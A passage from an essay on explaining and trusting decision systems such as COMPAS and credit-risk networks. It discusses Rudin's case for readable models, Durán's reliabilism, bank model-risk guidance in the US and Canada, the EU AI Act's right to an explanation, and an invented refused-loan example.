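Two systems can also produce similar outputs in different ways. COMPAS is a secret scoring system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The formula could then predict the scores fairly well while misdescribing how COMPAS produced them.

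This is a strong argument against simple stand-ins for a whole system, but it doesn't apply to explanations of a single sensitivity, which can be true because they leave out nearly everything else. For example, on a dry road, the braking network's distance rises by 2.99 m between 20 and 21 m/s. That statement is completely faithful to the network but couldn't replace it.

Rudin also has practical objections that don't depend on imitation. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three pieces of information, the figure would be about 3 per cent. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to.

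### Whether readable systems are accurate enough

These arguments would matter less if readable systems made many more mistakes than opaque ones. Rudin thinks they usually don't, at least when the data come in meaningful columns, such as age or income.

One piece of evidence is a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

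With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else they predict no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

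That result is less relevant to neural networks than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a learned system. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gain no accuracy from keeping the model secret, but it doesn't show whether they would gain any from using a neural network.

A 2018 competition on credit risk is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay, and then to explain it. One team instead submitted a system that people could read in full. It did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where different methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions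 more than changing the method did.

Rudin offers a general reason to expect this. Many different systems often fit a limited dataset almost equally well. Rudin calls these systems the Rashomon set and argues that a larger set is more likely to include one that people can understand. Caraker and colleagues found in 2026 that retraining changed the ranking of inputs in most of the datasets they studied. This suggests that many datasets do allow several good systems, as Rudin argues, but it doesn't show that any of those systems is simple.

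The argument is also much weaker for data such as images or the state of the atmosphere. Nobody has a short list of rules that forecasts the weather from 72 million numbers. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with typical examples and is about as accurate as an ordinary network, but only its last steps are readable.

Rudin's policy proposal allows for such cases. It would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable system performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Under either rule, a hospital could use a network that nobody can explain if nothing readable matched it. Both rules are weaker than the use reading, which would forbid the network however much better it was.

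### Trusting a system because it is reliable

People rely on many things that they can't explain, including their own eyesight. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a similar attitude to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that scientists can trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

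Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this to learned systems. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time. It must also tend to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet, so a good record isn't enough. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, established scientific knowledge and practice, and the judgement of the scientific community. Scientists trust microscopes for similar reasons, since they know the optics and roughly what they should see, and other trained people can check.

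Durán illustrates the difference between accuracy and reliability with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. Given one photograph from each group, the network distinguished them correctly about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, it did no better than guessing, so it hadn't simply memorised the faces. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Describing which facial measurements the network used would explain how it reached the answer, but not why anyone should believe it.

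Durán is right about this network, but the example shows that reliabilism needs some insight too. The network did well on its technical tests, but we have reason to distrust it because nothing we know about crime suggests that one can read it from a face. Durán can consistently require this knowledge of the subject without requiring knowledge of how the network works. But if knowledge of the subject is needed, a long list of correct answers can't justify trust on its own.

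Looking at what a network responds to can also show that it is unreliable. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. This may have improved its results in the hospitals that supplied its training data, presumably because staff use mobile machines for patients who are too ill to move. Its accuracy could fall sharply in a hospital with different equipment. Tests in other hospitals might have exposed the problem without any explanation, but only if someone had run them before relying on the network.

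*A moving target* raises a harder problem for reliabilism, about what a doctor should do after disagreeing with a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the reliabilist answer, which is to defer to whichever of them is more reliable, and concludes that for now it doesn't settle such disagreements. Some arithmetic shows why it might not. Suppose the system is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the doctor about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system is right only 69 per cent of the time:

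0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

Deferring to the system is still the better choice, but the chance that the system is right is much lower than 90 per cent. If the doctor disagrees because of something the system has no data on, such as what the patient said that morning, the doctor could easily be more likely to be right. To judge whether this is the case, the doctor needs to know which facts the system used, but not how it combined them.

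Whether a model's record is reason enough to trust it also depends on how quickly people can discover its mistakes. Forecasters see within days whether a storm arrived. A bank sees whether people repay the loans it grants, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its record can therefore look excellent while it wrongly refuses many people. Rudin's examples from courts have the same problem, since nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done if released. Explanations matter more in such cases because people can't find these errors by checking outcomes.

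Durán's theory is also about when to believe an output, which is only part of deciding how to treat someone. Even if a bank is justified in believing that an applicant probably won't repay, it may owe the applicant a reason.

### What bank regulators ask for

In April 2026 three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a bank's easily explained rule never to lend to anyone under 18. A network that estimates the risk of default counts as a model whether or not anyone can explain it.

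The agencies expect banks to test their models and understand their limitations. To check whether a model's design is sound, a bank can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The sections on development, validation and monitoring don't mention sensitivity analysis by name. None of this is compulsory, since the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider it new and quickly changing.

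Canada comes closer to making people part of the definition. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply a new version of its *Guideline E-23* from 1 May 2027. Until then the older version applies, and it covers only institutions that take deposits, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The new version defines a model as having three components. One takes in data, another identifies relationships between inputs, and the last presents outputs "in a format that is useful and meaningful" to the institution's staff.

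Read literally, this means a system whose outputs meant nothing to anyone wouldn't be a model. But a loan officer can find "12 per cent risk of default" meaningful without knowing why it isn't 10 per cent. OSFI also tells institutions to consider "alternative controls" for black-box models, which would make no sense if a black box couldn't be a model.

The guideline instead makes explainability a duty of institutions, which must set requirements for it when they develop a model. These requirements may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. The guideline's list of development standards doesn't single out sensitivity analysis. When financial institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it throughout the model's life cycle. Others complained that the definition of a model was too broad, but OSFI left it "intentionally broad".

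### A right to an explanation in the European Union

The US and Canadian texts mainly aim to protect financial institutions from bad models, while Article 86 of the EU's AI Act protects people affected by decisions. According to the current wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the article applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

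The article places the duty to explain on the organisation that used the system. If a loan officer made the final decision, the bank would have to explain how the officer used the score, which research on the network's weights couldn't reveal. The article doesn't define a model or explainability, and it doesn't require a sensitivity analysis.

It is hard to tell when this right begins. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, an amending law passed that July, didn't change this date. However, Mondaq reports that the Omnibus postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027.

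The legal text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A borrower will therefore probably have trouble using Article 86 before December 2027, though the Omnibus doesn't explicitly settle this. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before that date, unless their designs later change significantly. A bank could seemingly keep using an old system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

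Borrowers may already have a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and where they do, Article 86 doesn't apply. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes a case in Austria in which a woman wanted a phone contract and an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company that held the rating refused to explain it, partly to protect its trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind her own rating.

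BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants explanations under Article 86 to cover what data a system used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome, so that people can spot violations of their rights and complain. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that people need to see errors to use a right to correct them, and need to see which factors counted to use a right against discrimination.

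### A refused loan

In an invented example, Ana has debts of €20,000 and savings of €8,000, and applies for a loan. The bank's network estimates her risk of default at 12 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. When Ana asks why, the bank runs the network again with different inputs.

| Change to Ana's application | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Refused |
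| €5,000 less debt | 9.5% | Approved |
| €5,000 less debt and €5,000 less savings | 11% | Refused |
| €500 more pay each week | 9% | Approved |

The bank can now tell Ana that she would have got the loan with €5,000 less debt. This is exactly true of the network, and the bank could find it out without understanding the network. But if Ana uses her savings to pay off the debt, the bank will refuse her again. To be useful, an explanation has to include what else stays the same, and preferably start from something Ana could do. Rudin similarly objects that the best advice is whatever is easiest for the applicant, and the bank doesn't know whether Ana would find it easier to save money or to get a better job.

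If Ana suspects a mistake, she mainly needs to see the inputs, where she may notice that the bank has counted a debt she paid off last year. If she suspects discrimination, a list of inputs may not be enough, because her postcode could be standing in for her ethnic origin. Someone would have to change the postcode, see whether the model's output changes, and then investigate why postcodes predict default in the bank's data.

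None of this explains why the network lowers its estimate when debt falls. Perhaps part of its activity represents debt as a share of income. Engineers could test this with a probe and an intervention. If they were right, they could predict how the network's estimates would change for other applicants whose debt or income changed. The criterion requires this kind of explanation.

Even that wouldn't show that the network is right about Ana. People with small debts may repay more often because they are careful with money, rather than because small debts are easier to manage. If a relative paid off €5,000 of Ana's debt, the network's estimate of her risk would fall, but Ana would be no more careful. The bank would need evidence about borrowers to find out whether her actual risk had fallen too.

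A readable system would make some of this easier. Rudin gives the example of a lender that refuses applicants who meet any of several conditions, such as having at least four bad past debts, or having a short credit history and at least one bad debt. Any condition that a refused applicant meets is a complete and accurate reason for the refusal. Fixing that condition may not get them the loan, because they may also meet another. But the lender can find any others by reading the list, while a bank with a network has to guess which changes to try.
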